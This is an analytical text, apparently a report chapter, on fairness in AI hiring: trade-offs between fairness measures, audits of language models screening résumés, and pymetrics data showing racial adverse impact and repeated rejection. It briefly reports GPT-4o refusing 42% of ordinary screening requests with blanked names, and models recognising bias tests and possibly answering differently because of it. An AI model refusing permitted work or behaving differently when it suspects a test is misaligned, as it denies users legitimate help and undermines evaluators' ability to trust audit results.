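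Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that output a probability. They set three conditions. The first, calibration, requires for example that about 70% of the people in each group who score 0.7 turn out to be positives, meaning people who have whatever the tool looks for. The other two require that positives have the same average score in both groups, and that negatives do too. A tool can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or its predictions are perfect. This holds however the scores are produced, so it applies to human judges as well.

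Suppose two groups have base rates of 50% and 20%. If the scores are calibrated, each group's average score equals its base rate, so the averages differ by 0.3. If positives also have the same average score in both groups, and so do negatives, the group averages can differ only because one group has a larger share of positives. The difference is then 0.3 times the distance between the average positive score and the average negative score. That distance must therefore be 1, which requires every positive to score 1 and every negative to score 0.

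Equal pass rates have the same problem. Suppose that 50% of group A's applicants and 20% of group B's can do a job, and that a hiring tool misjudges 20% of the capable applicants and 20% of the others in each group. It passes 50% of A and 32% of B. The impact ratio is 0.64, well below four-fifths, although the tool is equally accurate for both groups. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) concludes that when base rates differ, only random selection can produce both equal selection rates and equal error rates.

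Matsui Smola and Smola prove that no finite list of comparisons can certify that a tool is fair. If the two groups' data differ at all, some comparison not on the list will show a gap. For example, suppose 100 men and 100 women apply from each of two ethnic groups. The tool passes 70 of the men and 30 of the women from the first group, and 30 of the men and 70 of the women from the second. The impact ratio is 1.0 by sex and 1.0 by ethnic group, but women from the first group pass at less than half the rate of women from the second.

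The gap that the list misses may be one that nobody minds, such as a difference in average CV length, which makes the theorem less alarming. Matsui Smola and Smola also show that each well-chosen addition to the list reduces the worst gap that can remain.

### Which mistakes matter, and to whom

Few people need every measure to be equal across groups, because mistakes harm particular people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives three examples. If a screening test only triggers a second look, it may need to miss equally few people in each group. If a court uses a score to decide whom to detain, the false-positive rate matters most, because a false positive is someone detained who would not have offended. A doctor who applies one cut-off to every patient needs calibrated scores.

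In hiring, a false negative denies a capable applicant a chance at a job, while a false positive mostly wastes the employer's time on an interview. Applicants would therefore want false-negative rates to be equal across groups. With AI-text detectors, false positives do more harm, because they flag honest students' work as machine-written.

Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if the same score means different things in two groups, whoever reads it has an incentive to treat people with that score differently. A teacher who learned that half of group B's flags were wrong, but fewer of group A's, would be right to doubt group B's flags more. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, therefore matters most when a person interprets the flag. If the penalty follows automatically, no one uses that information, and the case for comparing error rates gets stronger.

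### Whether the base rates are real

The impossibility result takes the base rates as given, but they may be wrong. Chouldechova raised this problem about COMPAS, because the records show only detected offences. In the FBI figures cited, US police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many people recorded as not reoffending may have done so. If police catch one group more often than another, the comparison of error rates will be misleading.

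The equivalent problem in employment records is label bias. Suppose two groups of 1,000 applicants each contain 500 capable people, but managers wrongly recorded 150 of group B's capable people as unsuitable. A perfect tool passes 500 from each group. According to the records, its false-positive rate is 0% in group A and 23% in group B, so it appears too lenient with B. A tool that copies the managers makes no recorded mistakes. Only its selection rates, 50% for A and 35% for B, suggest a problem, because they are calculated without the managers' labels.

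*The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) used data from a large audit study of age discrimination, in which researchers had sent applications to real employers to see how they responded. A common technique resamples the data until the base rates are equal across groups. The resulting models seemed to treat the groups alike by the usual measures, but the researchers found a disparity of about 10% once they measured it properly. An earlier version of the paper (2025) explains the correction, which estimates how likely it is that each application met with discrimination and adjusts the labels to match. This is only possible because an audit study controls what differs between applications, which an ordinary employer's records don't do.

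Some differences in base rates may still be real. An employer that requires five years of experience will probably find fewer qualified people in a younger group. An auditor can't distinguish that case from biased records using selection rates alone, and has to look at how the labels were produced.

### Settling for nearly equal

The theorems concern exact equality, which few people would insist on. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, counted the combinations of error rates and precision that are mathematically possible if the groups may differ a little on each. On their grid, the count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. With a tolerance of 5 points, many combinations were possible as long as the groups' base rates were less than 20 points apart, and Bell and colleagues say that differences of 10 to 15 points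 are common.

In the detector example, the gap in false-positive rates depends heavily on the base rates. With base rates of 50% and 40%, and a precision of 80% and a false-negative rate of 20% for both groups, the false-positive rates are 20% and 13%. Lowering precision in the second group to 78% brings the gap below 5 points. With base rates of 50% and 20%, the gap is 15 points, and lowering the second group's precision to 75% narrows it only to 13.

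Bell and colleagues then looked at 16 prediction tasks in five real datasets, including school exams and loan defaults. In many of the tasks, they could select people so that all three measures were nearly equal, without any loss of precision. No such selection existed for a German exam in Ukraine, where the base rates of rural and urban students were 18 points apart. The experiment's main weakness is that the program selecting people had access to the true outcomes. A tool that has to predict the outcomes may not be able to find a nearly fair selection even where one exists.

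Bell and colleagues also found that near-equality is easier to reach when there are fewer places to fill. But a tolerance in percentage points is much too generous when an employer rejects almost everyone. Suppose that 5,000 people from each group apply for 100 posts, and that 1,000 in each group are capable. The employer hires 70 capable people from group A and 30 from group B. Precision is 100% in both groups, and the false-positive rate is zero. The false-negative rates are 93% and 97%, which is within a tolerance of 5 points. The tool therefore counts as fair on all three measures, even though a capable person from group B had less than half the chance of being hired that a capable person from group A had. The impact ratio, at 0.43, does show this gap.

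### Fair and useless

A tool can do well on all of these measures and still be bad at selecting people. Software that ignored the application and passed three people in ten at random would have a selection rate of 30% in every group. In each group, it would wrongly pass 30% of the unsuitable people and wrongly reject 70% of the capable ones. Its precision would equal the base rate, so groups with equal base rates would also have equal precision. Kleinberg and colleagues use a similar example, in which everybody gets the same score. That score meets all their conditions when base rates are equal, but it doesn't help an employer tell capable applicants from unsuitable ones.

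A hiring tool can appear unbiased because it barely distinguishes between candidates, a problem that Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, calls the "Illusion of Neutrality". Webster tested eight AI chatbots on résumés. All of them could broadly tell a strong application from a weak one, but several that appeared relatively unbiased failed to distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience when the résumés didn't match the job. These were free, general-purpose chatbots from mid-2025, which newer models have since overtaken, and Webster warns against equating them with the hiring systems that companies buy. Whatever the model, though, an auditor who compares only the groups' scores can miss this problem. In Webster's test, that auditor would have rated some of the chatbots that were worst at judging résumés as the fairest.

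Webster therefore proposes testing every tool for competence as well as bias, but the Uniform Guidelines require an employer to document validity only if the selection process has an adverse impact. A random filter has an adverse impact only by chance, so it normally wouldn't trigger this requirement, even though it turns away 70% of the capable people who apply.

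## Do language models that screen résumés favour some groups?

Many language models still produce different results when only the name on a résumé changes. In recent audits the gaps are mostly small, and newer models more often favour women and Black applicants than men and white applicants. The audits' findings conflict, partly because researchers ask the models for different things, such as a yes or no, a score, a salary or a ranking.

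### Paired audits of human employers

The best-known paired audits tested human employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Résumés with names common among white Americans got about 50% more callbacks than those with names common among Black Americans (callback rates of roughly 9.7% and 6.5%).

Kline, Rose and Walters repeated the experiment on a much larger scale in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). They sent 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. Most jobs received four pairs of applications, and each pair had one distinctively white name and one distinctively Black name. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The impact ratio is 0.92, well above four-fifths, but a gap this large would almost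 never arise by chance in so many applications.

Names can hint at family income as well as race. Kline and colleagues therefore compared the different first names within each race and sex, and found that the choice of name had no significant effect. They also found that discrimination varied widely between companies. The fifth of firms that discriminated most by race accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gender gap was close to zero because some firms favoured men and others favoured women.

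### Fourteen models and a yes-or-no question

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran the same kind of test on 14 language models released between 2023 and April 2026. They took 6,006 real US postings for entry-level jobs and invented four pairs of candidates for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The two candidates in a pair had the same schooling, work history, age and gender, and only their names differed. Each model read one profile at a time and was told to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

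Most pairs reveal nothing about bias, because the model gives both candidates the same answer. McNemar's test uses only the pairs that the model splits. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which only the candidate with the white name got a yes, and *c* the number in which only the candidate with the Black name did. Without bias, the two should be about equal. The test statistic is:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

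GPT-3.5 favoured the white name in 953 pairs and the Black name in 443. The difference of 510 pairs, divided by 24,024, is a gap of 2.12 percentage points. The test statistic is 186, and a value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than one time in 20. GPT-5.4-mini favoured the white name in 871 pairs and the Black name in 904, a gap of 0.14 points in the opposite direction, with a test statistic of 0.6.

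Gao and colleagues compared 48,048 pairs per model for gender. In the table, a positive gap means the model favoured white or male names, and a negative gap means it favoured Black or female names.

| Who decided | Share of "yes" answers (race test) | White minus Black names (points) | Male minus female names (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human employers (Kline and colleagues) | 24% | +2.1 | about 0 |
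| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35† | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | −0.16† | −0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | −0.37† | −0.03† |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16† | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | −0.40† | no result |
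| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14† | +0.11† |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18† |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

† Not statistically significant after allowing for the number of models tested.

GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favoured white and male names. No later model did so significantly. Seven of the 13 later models clearly favoured Black names, and nine of the 12 with gender results clearly favoured women.

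Gao and colleagues say GPT-3.5's racial gap is larger than the human gap, which they put at 1.6 points. But Kline and colleagues' main estimate of the human gap is 2.1 points, which is about equal to GPT-3.5's.

Gao and colleagues suspect that the reversal came from alignment training, in which companies teach a model how to behave after it has learned from a mass of raw text. On this account, models learned a preference for white names from the raw text, and alignment training first over-corrected it and then brought it close to zero. The three main OpenAI models fit this explanation, with gaps of +2.12, −0.61 and −0.14. It fits less well with GLM-5.1, the newest model in the audit, which favoured Black names more than any other model except the small Llama-3.1. The comparison also relies on a single model for the period before the reversal, and that model answered yes for 91% of candidates.

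Most of the gaps are too small to violate the four-fifths rule. Even Llama-3.1-8B's 3-point racial gap gives an impact ratio of about 0.93. The exception is Claude 3 Haiku's gender gap. That model passed only a quarter of candidates, so its 5.8-point gap means men passed at about 0.79 times the rate of women.

These results look very different from those of Wilson and Caliskan's widely cited audit (2024). *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the three models in that audit favoured female names in only 11.1% of cases. They were embedding models, which turn a résumé and a job description into lists of numbers and measure how close the two lists are. The models in the newer audits are chat models, which read instructions and write an answer, so the older finding is a poor guide to them. None of the newer audits tested an embedding model, so the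 table above gives no reassurance to employers who still use one to rank résumés.

### Audits that disagree

A study in Japan also found a preference for women. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) converted 60 real résumés into *rirekisho*, the standard Japanese format, and put 12 male and 12 female first names on each, always with the surname Sato. Five models scored the candidates out of ten for jobs as a finance manager, doctor, secretary or nurse. Female names scored 0.16 points higher on average, with an advantage in all four jobs that was largest for the secretary. GPT-4o showed the strongest preference. Llama 3.3 70B's preference was too small to be significant, although the abstract reports the bias for all five models.

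Hoffstedde and colleagues then tried two remedies. Telling the models to disregard the candidate's name and gender reduced the preference somewhat in GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek but increased it in Llama. Blanking out the names removed nearly all of the preference, but GPT-4o refused to answer 42% of the requests with blanked-out names, apparently because the blanks set off its safety filter.

In November 2026, Keita and colleagues found that language models favoured men when estimating salaries from résumés. They gave each of 2,484 anonymized résumés 12 identities, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for each version in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior HR expert. The average estimate was higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1.0% to 2.8%. Differences between ethnic groups varied much more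 from model to model.

The conflict with the other audits is smaller than it looks, because the male and female versions differed in more than the name. A woman might be an "understanding" professional and a "people manager", while a man with the same career was a "technical" professional and a "technical lead". On 300 résumés, the researchers combined each gender's name, title and pronouns with both kinds of wording. They tested four models in two roles, ordinary recruiter and senior expert. The male-coded wording raised the salary for all four models in both roles. The male name, title and pronouns raised it for three models as ordinary recruiter, but for only one as senior expert.

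Part of the gap therefore comes from the name line, and the type of question may explain why the gap favours men. A salary estimate is partly a forecast of what employers pay, and employers still pay women less than comparable men. A model could favour women for interviews and still predict lower salaries for them. An employer that based offers on such estimates would reproduce the existing pay gap in its own payroll. The models in this audit, which include GPT-3.5, are also old.

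Another November 2026 audit, *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb), found that names had little effect on résumé scores. None of the four models showed a significant overall difference between surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which the constitution protects, and other Indian surnames. With names typical of US ethnic groups, only Nemotron-3-Ultra showed a significant overall difference. It gave one orthopaedic surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 under Hispanic male names and 85 under South Asian female names.

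Individual scores could still differ widely. GPT-OSS-120B gave a résumé missing two qualifications 55 points under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy, though the complete résumé had scored 85 under both names. Roy and colleagues picked out such cases after seeing the results, and some large differences will occur by chance among thousands of scores. Such differences still matter to applicants, since a real tool may score a résumé only once.

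The job advert can also affect how a model treats candidates. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models gave women lower scores when the advert used assertive, competitive language, and cooperative language partly reversed this. Adverts with coded exclusionary phrases lowered the scores of non-white candidates much more. But these effects came mainly from a label stating the candidate's group. Few real résumés carry such a label, so the experiment probably shows more bias than a name alone would trigger.

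### How the question changes the answer

Some of these contradictions might come from the format of the test. Lukk (2026) reported that, in decisions about charitable aid, the same models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They fixed their main test before collecting data, which stops researchers from searching the results for a pattern and then presenting it as the question they set out to answer.

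Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, answered 40,726 requests to rate profiles from 1 to 5, give yes-or-no decisions, or rank groups of four candidates, with ties allowed. The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, profiles with Black names scored 0.05 points higher than those with white names, and the rates of "yes" answers differed by 0.2 percentage points.

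A result like this can simply mean that the test is too weak. Vohra and Ravikiran checked by planting biases of known size in the triage rankings. They estimated a planted effect of 0.50 at 0.48, but couldn't reliably detect effects of 0.05 or 0.10. Extra data on hiring let them rule out a ranking penalty as large as the one Lukk had reported. The audit is therefore much stronger evidence against large name effects than against small ones, and it used only 12 hiring profiles.

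The rankings also show why equal treatment in a test can be misleading. When four candidates had the same profile but names from four ethnic groups, the models declared a tie every time. They did the same when the candidates differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties aren't specific to race. The researchers later showed the models the requests and asked what they had been for. The models described the hobby and neighbourhood sets as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time, as often as the sets that differed in race. The results therefore don't show whether the models tied the candidates because the profiles matched or because the exercise looked like a test.

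Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on disguised sets, in which the four candidates differed in quality and each ethnic group appeared equally often at every quality level and position. The candidate listed first in these sets gained 0.11 places. That advantage was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest effect of any ethnic group. The difference could be due to chance, so the order of the list mattered about as much as the names did, and possibly more.

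The researchers also nearly reported a false finding of bias, because the Black names in the test of reworded instructions had landed on weaker applications. The new wording seemed to shift the results against Black applicants by 0.32 points, but the effect shrank to 0.01 once the researchers compared the same applications.

Other audits forbid ties, which can produce a large gap between groups. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) added short passages about community work and interests to 20 invented résumés for jobs in Sydney, to suggest one of five ethnic backgrounds. When nine models had to choose between two versions, the impact ratio between minority and Anglo backgrounds was 0.39, which is severe adverse impact under the four-fifths rule. When the models could declare a tie, seven of them did so at least 94% of the time, and the gap disappeared.

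Chen and Xiao conclude that the forced choice produced the gap. The models overwhelmingly picked whichever résumé came first. They also chose a résumé with an added passage that suggested no ethnic background more often than any of the ethnic versions, including the Anglo one, so their choices seemed to depend on something other than ethnicity.

That is a good reason not to describe the models as prejudiced, but the 0.39 still matters. An employer with far more applicants than posts has to put some people ahead of others. If its screening tool forces a choice, as the experiment did, the gap affects applicants whatever its cause. An audit should therefore use the same format as the tool, with ties only if the tool allows them.

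The direction of the order effect also varies. In Roy and colleagues' audit, all four models picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. Two of them, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, chose it less than half the time when it came first. A vendor therefore can't assume that models prefer the top of the list, and has to run each comparison in both orders to see whether the winner changes.

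### Can the models pick the better candidate?

Most audits of language models don't check whether a model can tell a strong application from a weak one, because nobody knows for certain which of two real applicants is better. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, built pairs of résumés in which the better one was known. For each of 186 real job descriptions, they had language models write a résumé that met exactly the stated requirements. They then removed one to three required qualifications, or added one to three preferred ones. The model being tested should prefer the résumé with more of the listed qualifications.

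Nine models from 2024 and 2025 compared the résumés and could call a tie. The table shows results for five of them. Where it gives a range, one figure is for résumés written by Claude and the other for résumés written by Gemini.

| Model | Right choice, one qualification apart | Right choice, three apart | Share of errors that chose the weaker candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 7% |
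| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 10% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% | 6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 65% |

Llama 3.3 70B did worse than a coin toss on the closest pairs, and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B did better, but nearly all of the larger model's errors were ties. When the smaller model erred, it usually chose the wrong person. Castleman and colleagues argue that ties are the safer mistake because a person can look again. That holds only if someone does, since the order of the list may decide if the software breaks ties by itself.

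The pairs were also easier to judge than real applications. When Castleman and colleagues used real résumés posted on Reddit, the share of correct choices fell by nine percentage points on average. Real candidates also rarely differ so clearly. Usually one has more experience and the other a better degree, so deciding which choice is correct requires a judgement about the job.

Castleman and colleagues added signs of race and gender to pairs of résumés with equal qualifications. When the models had to choose one, they generally picked white men least often, though GPT-5 chose nearly evenly among the groups. White men also fared worst when ties were allowed and the résumés stated the candidate's group openly, for example through an award from a professional association for that group. In that test, models wrongly preferred a white man 14% of the time and candidates from the other groups 24%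 of the time. Part of the difference may arise because awards for white men as such are rare and look odd on a résumé. Models made fewer of these errors when only names signalled race and gender.

Roy and colleagues ran a similar test on newer models, with 14 jobs in India and 15 versions of a résumé for each. Their results cast doubt on yes-or-no answers. The table shows for how many of the 14 jobs a model's judgement became less favourable after the researchers removed three required qualifications.

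| Model | Score out of 100 dropped | Rate of "shortlist" answers dropped |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 13 of 14 jobs | 5 of 14 jobs |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 14 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14 of 14 | 11 of 14 |

For a backend software engineer job, MiniMax-M3 scored the complete résumé at 72.0 and the version without three required skills at 59.5, but shortlisted both every time. Fifteen specialists checked a sample of the edited résumés and agreed with the intended order in about 80% of judgements, so experts may disagree about whether some of the "weaker" résumés were weaker, but that can't explain why MiniMax-M3 gave the second résumé a lower score and still shortlisted it.

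Audits that rely on yes-or-no answers, as Gao and colleagues' does, can miss bias in a lenient model. If a model would shortlist an applicant without three required skills, a small preference for a name won't change its answer. A model that shortlists everyone has a perfect impact ratio of 1.0. Chen and Xiao had this problem because most of their models advanced every candidate. The yes rates in Gao and colleagues' audit ranged from 13% to 91%, so gaps were measurable, but a near-zero gap from a lenient model is weak evidence that the model ignores names.

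Scores out of 100 are more sensitive but hard to compare between models. Roy and colleagues found that the cut-off that best reproduced each model's own shortlisting decisions ranged from 53 to 73. An employer who switched models but kept the old cut-off could therefore end up rejecting different applicants.

### What swapping a name cannot show

Tests that change only the name on a résumé can't detect a penalty for career breaks or for anything else that differs between real applicants from different groups.

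A résumé without a name can also reveal a person's background. In Chen and Xiao's experiment, the models identified the intended ethnic background 76% of the time from the added passages alone, although every résumé listed English as the only language. They were always right with explicit cues, and right 9% to 69% of the time with subtle ones, depending on the model. But when the models scored the résumés, the average difference between minority and Anglo versions was below 0.13 points out of 100. A model can therefore detect a person's background without using it much, at least when it scores one résumé at a time. The added passages also had little to do with the job, unlike the differences in career history that a screening tool is supposed to weigh.

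For *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) built 60,800 résumés from US population surveys, so that education, experience, names and addresses vary with race, sex and age roughly as they do among real workers. They divided the difference between two groups' scores into a part that comes through education and experience and a part that comes through name and address. An employer may be able to justify the first part as a business necessity under US law, but will struggle to justify the second.

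The calculation estimates how the average score would change if only the education and experience, or only the names and addresses, were different. Suppose group B's average score is 60. It rises to 66 with group A's education and experience but B's names and addresses, and to 61 with A's names and addresses but B's education and experience. With both from A, it reaches 69, which is group A's average.

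1. If careers change first, they add 6 points, and the names then add 3.
2. If names change first, they add 1 point, and the careers then add 8.
3. The order is arbitrary, so the method averages the two results. Careers account for (6 + 8) / 2 = 7 points and names for (3 + 1) / 2 = 2 points.

These add up to the full gap of 9. A paired audit would find a gap of 1 or 3, depending on whether its invented résumés resembled group B's careers or group A's, and would miss the rest. This may be one reason two name-swap audits of the same model can give different results. Yu and colleagues applied the method to eight models in five occupations and identified five patterns of discrimination that a simple comparison of group results had missed.

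The weak point is deciding what belongs in which part. Counting years of experience as job-related makes a gap look justified even if the extra years don't help anyone do the job better, or if one group has fewer of them because of past discrimination. An address may be a proxy for race in hiring for one job and a fair consideration for another, such as one that requires the employee to live nearby. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their division is only one plausible choice.

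The résumés also cover only people aged 18 to 44 and list experience only as a number of years. They can't show how a model treats a 55-year-old, or whether it treats a mother returning to work after eighteen months away differently from a man with the same number of years of experience but no break.

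## What did the records of one widely used hiring tool show?

Audits with invented résumés show how a model reacts to a name, but not what happened to real applicants. The best evidence on that comes from pymetrics, the vendor whose games and scores were described earlier. Bommasani and colleagues obtained its records of 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Across all positions combined, the gaps between racial groups looked modest. But in about one in ten of the positions the researchers could test, the tool recommended Black applicants at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most favoured group. It also rejected some people from every job they applied for, and this happened more often than chance would predict.

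Outsiders rarely see records like these. Pymetrics shared them under an agreement that let it remove confidential information from a draft but not veto the findings. Its owner, Harver, did not respond to a request for comment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*).

### How each model learned whom to recommend

Each pymetrics model is trained to distinguish a client's current staff from random players in the vendor's database, and it recommends applicants who score above 0.5. On average, 58% of a position's applicants score that high. Some of the 1,746 positions shared a model, so there were 555 models.

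Neither set of players was chosen for doing the job badly, so a habit the staff happen to share can count as much as one that helps them work. Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether the games predict performance, so we can't tell from their results how many rejected applicants would have been good at the jobs.

Pymetrics also tries to remove group differences from each model before an employer uses it. A company-funded study of seven models found that the training process constrained them to avoid adverse impact. A model can pass that kind of check and still produce a gap later, since the people who apply for a particular job may play the games differently from the people in the check.

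### Pooled and position by position

Bommasani and colleagues first pooled every application from people who had stated their race, as pymetrics had in its earlier analysis. Every group's impact ratio was above 0.8, so the tool appeared to pass. They then analyzed each position separately, because US guidelines judge selection job by job. They counted a position as having adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was too large to attribute to chance.

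| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Pooled impact ratio | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact against the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

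The researchers tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had stated their race, so the 10.6% is a share of 772 positions, not all 1,746. It is also a cautious figure, because the researchers corrected for the false alarms that come with running hundreds of significance tests. The correction aims to limit false alarms to about one in 20 of the positions flagged. Without it, 136 positions (17.6%) showed adverse impact against Black applicants.

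The 82 positions drew a quarter of Black applicants' applications because they were busy, averaging nearly 500 Black applications each. Busy positions are also the easiest to flag. A job with 20 Black applicants could have an equally low ratio and not be flagged, because a gap among so few people might be due to chance.

Stanford HAI gives the figure as 26% of Black applicants, but 25.9% is the share of their applications. A larger share of Black applicants, 30.7%, applied to at least one of the 82 positions.

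Bommasani and colleagues calculated that 11,513 more Black applications for these positions would have got through if the tool had recommended Black applicants as often as the most favoured group. Dividing that by the 39,986 Black applications gives an average gap of about 29 percentage points. For Asian applicants, the shortfall was 29,320 applications and the average gap was about 25 points.

Sex alone made little difference, with adverse impact against women in 17 positions and against men in one. But 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, and 35% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact against Black men. These two figures come from a test that is harder to pass than the one in the table, because each group's rate must be at least four-fifths of the highest rate among a larger number of smaller groups.

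### How a pooled figure hides a gap

Suppose a vendor's tool screens applicants for a warehouse job and a finance job, and 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each. The tool passes 80 Black and 50 white applicants for the warehouse job, and 50 Black and 80 white applicants for the finance job. The impact ratio for each job is 50/80 = 0.625, with white applicants at a disadvantage for the warehouse job and Black applicants for the finance job. Across both jobs, the tool passes 130 of 200 applicants from each group, so the pooled ratio is 1.

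Stanford HAI uses the same pair of jobs to explain the finding. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, that this was "roughly the pattern we found". The table doesn't support that very well. If large gaps in opposite directions were cancelling out, many positions should show adverse impact against white applicants, but only four do.

Dilution is a better explanation for the numbers. Suppose that 100 people from each of two groups apply for each of ten jobs. In nine of the jobs the tool passes 60 from each group, and in the tenth it passes 60 from the first and 30 from the second. The tenth job has a ratio of 0.5, but the pooled totals are 600 and 570, a ratio of 0.95, even though no job favors the second group. An auditor who worked only from the totals would clear the vendor, and New York City's guidance to auditors appears to call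 for pooling the data this way.

Bana also pointed out that the earlier research covered far fewer positions, some of them overseas and perhaps outside US law. The same doubt applies to the new study, in which only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, more than half gave none, and the most common city was London. The four-fifths rule is a reasonable standard for jobs anywhere, but the agencies that apply it may have no authority over many of the 82 positions.

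The data's main weakness is that race is missing for 60% of applicants. Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask about it. Bommasani and colleagues expect their counts to be too low, because they had to leave out people who gave no answer and couldn't test positions where too few people had answered. They are right, but the percentages could be too high or too low, because the employers that allowed the question may differ from those that didn't.

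Pymetrics doesn't use applicants' names or photographs in its scoring, so the gaps must come from how people play. Bana guesses that some of the behaviour the games record is a proxy for race. One game measures tolerance for risk by having players pop balloons, and she noted that risk looks different to someone at the poverty line. She also suspected that the staff used to train the system were not very diverse. The study contains no causal evidence for either idea.

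### Turned down everywhere

Because pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, someone who applies again within that period is scored on the same results, sometimes by the same model. The researchers found 42 models that more than one company used, and 142 pairs of employers that shared at least one model. Someone who applied to both employers in a pair for jobs with the same model would get the same score twice. Few people did this. More often, different models scored the same results, and 12 of the games are common to every position.

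Systemic rejection means that one person is turned down everywhere they apply. Some of it will happen by bad luck, and the researchers needed to know how much. Their baseline assumes that the decisions are independent, as if a different, randomly chosen applicant had stood in for the person at each job. If someone applies to three positions that reject 30%, 40% and 50% of applicants, the baseline chance of three rejections is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 6%. With *s* for each position's selection rate, the chance for a person with *k* applications is:

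(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − s_k)

Averaging this over everyone who made *k* applications gives the rate to compare with the real one.

Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected the average 42% of applicants, about 3% would have got none. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, while the same rough calculation gives about one person in 6,000. But only 522 applicants made exactly ten applications, so the 4% represents about 21 people, and 84% of all applicants made only one application.

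The gap between the real rate and the baseline doesn't by itself show that sharing a vendor caused the rejections, because separate employers also tend to turn down the same weak applicants. Suppose that half of all applicants face a 20% chance of rejection at each job and the other half a 64% chance, which averages 42%. With four separate employers, 8.5% of people would be rejected by all four, close to the observed 10%. With ten, the figure would be 0.6%, well short of the observed 4%, but a wider spread between applicants could account for that difference too. People who find a job also stop applying, so those who reach ten applications include a larger share of the unlucky or unsuitable.

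Bommasani and colleagues tried to address this by running the same calculation on the 83,000 applications that Kline and colleagues had sent to 108 large companies. The baseline predicted those rejections well. For example, 29% of the invented applicants with four applications heard nothing from any employer, compared with a baseline of 33%. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the excess in the pymetrics data may be particular to screening by a single vendor. But Kline and colleagues had designed their applicants to be equally appealing, so there were no weak candidates whom several employers would have rejected. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of a shared vendor from the effect of real differences between people, and Bommasani and colleagues accept that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality.

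A simulation can show more than the records of real applications, because software can score people for jobs they never applied for. Pymetrics ran 495 of its models on a random sample of 1,000 applicants and got results for 939. Each of the 939 was recommended by at least 52 models.

Nobody applies for 495 kinds of job, so the researchers next built a more plausible set of models for each person. It contained the models that had assessed the person, plus every model that shared at least one applicant with those. This raised the average from 1.23 models per person to 145. The researchers then drew models at random from each person's set and counted the people whom every drawn model rejected. This share fell below 0.1% once 25 models were drawn. If the models had been independent, 10 would have been enough.

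Because 0.1% of 939 people is less than one person, the 25 is an estimate about a rare event and shouldn't be taken as a target. It is also optimistic, because two positions may use the same model, in which case the second application adds nothing, and because a recommendation only gets the applicant into the pile that a recruiter might read.

### The case against monoculture

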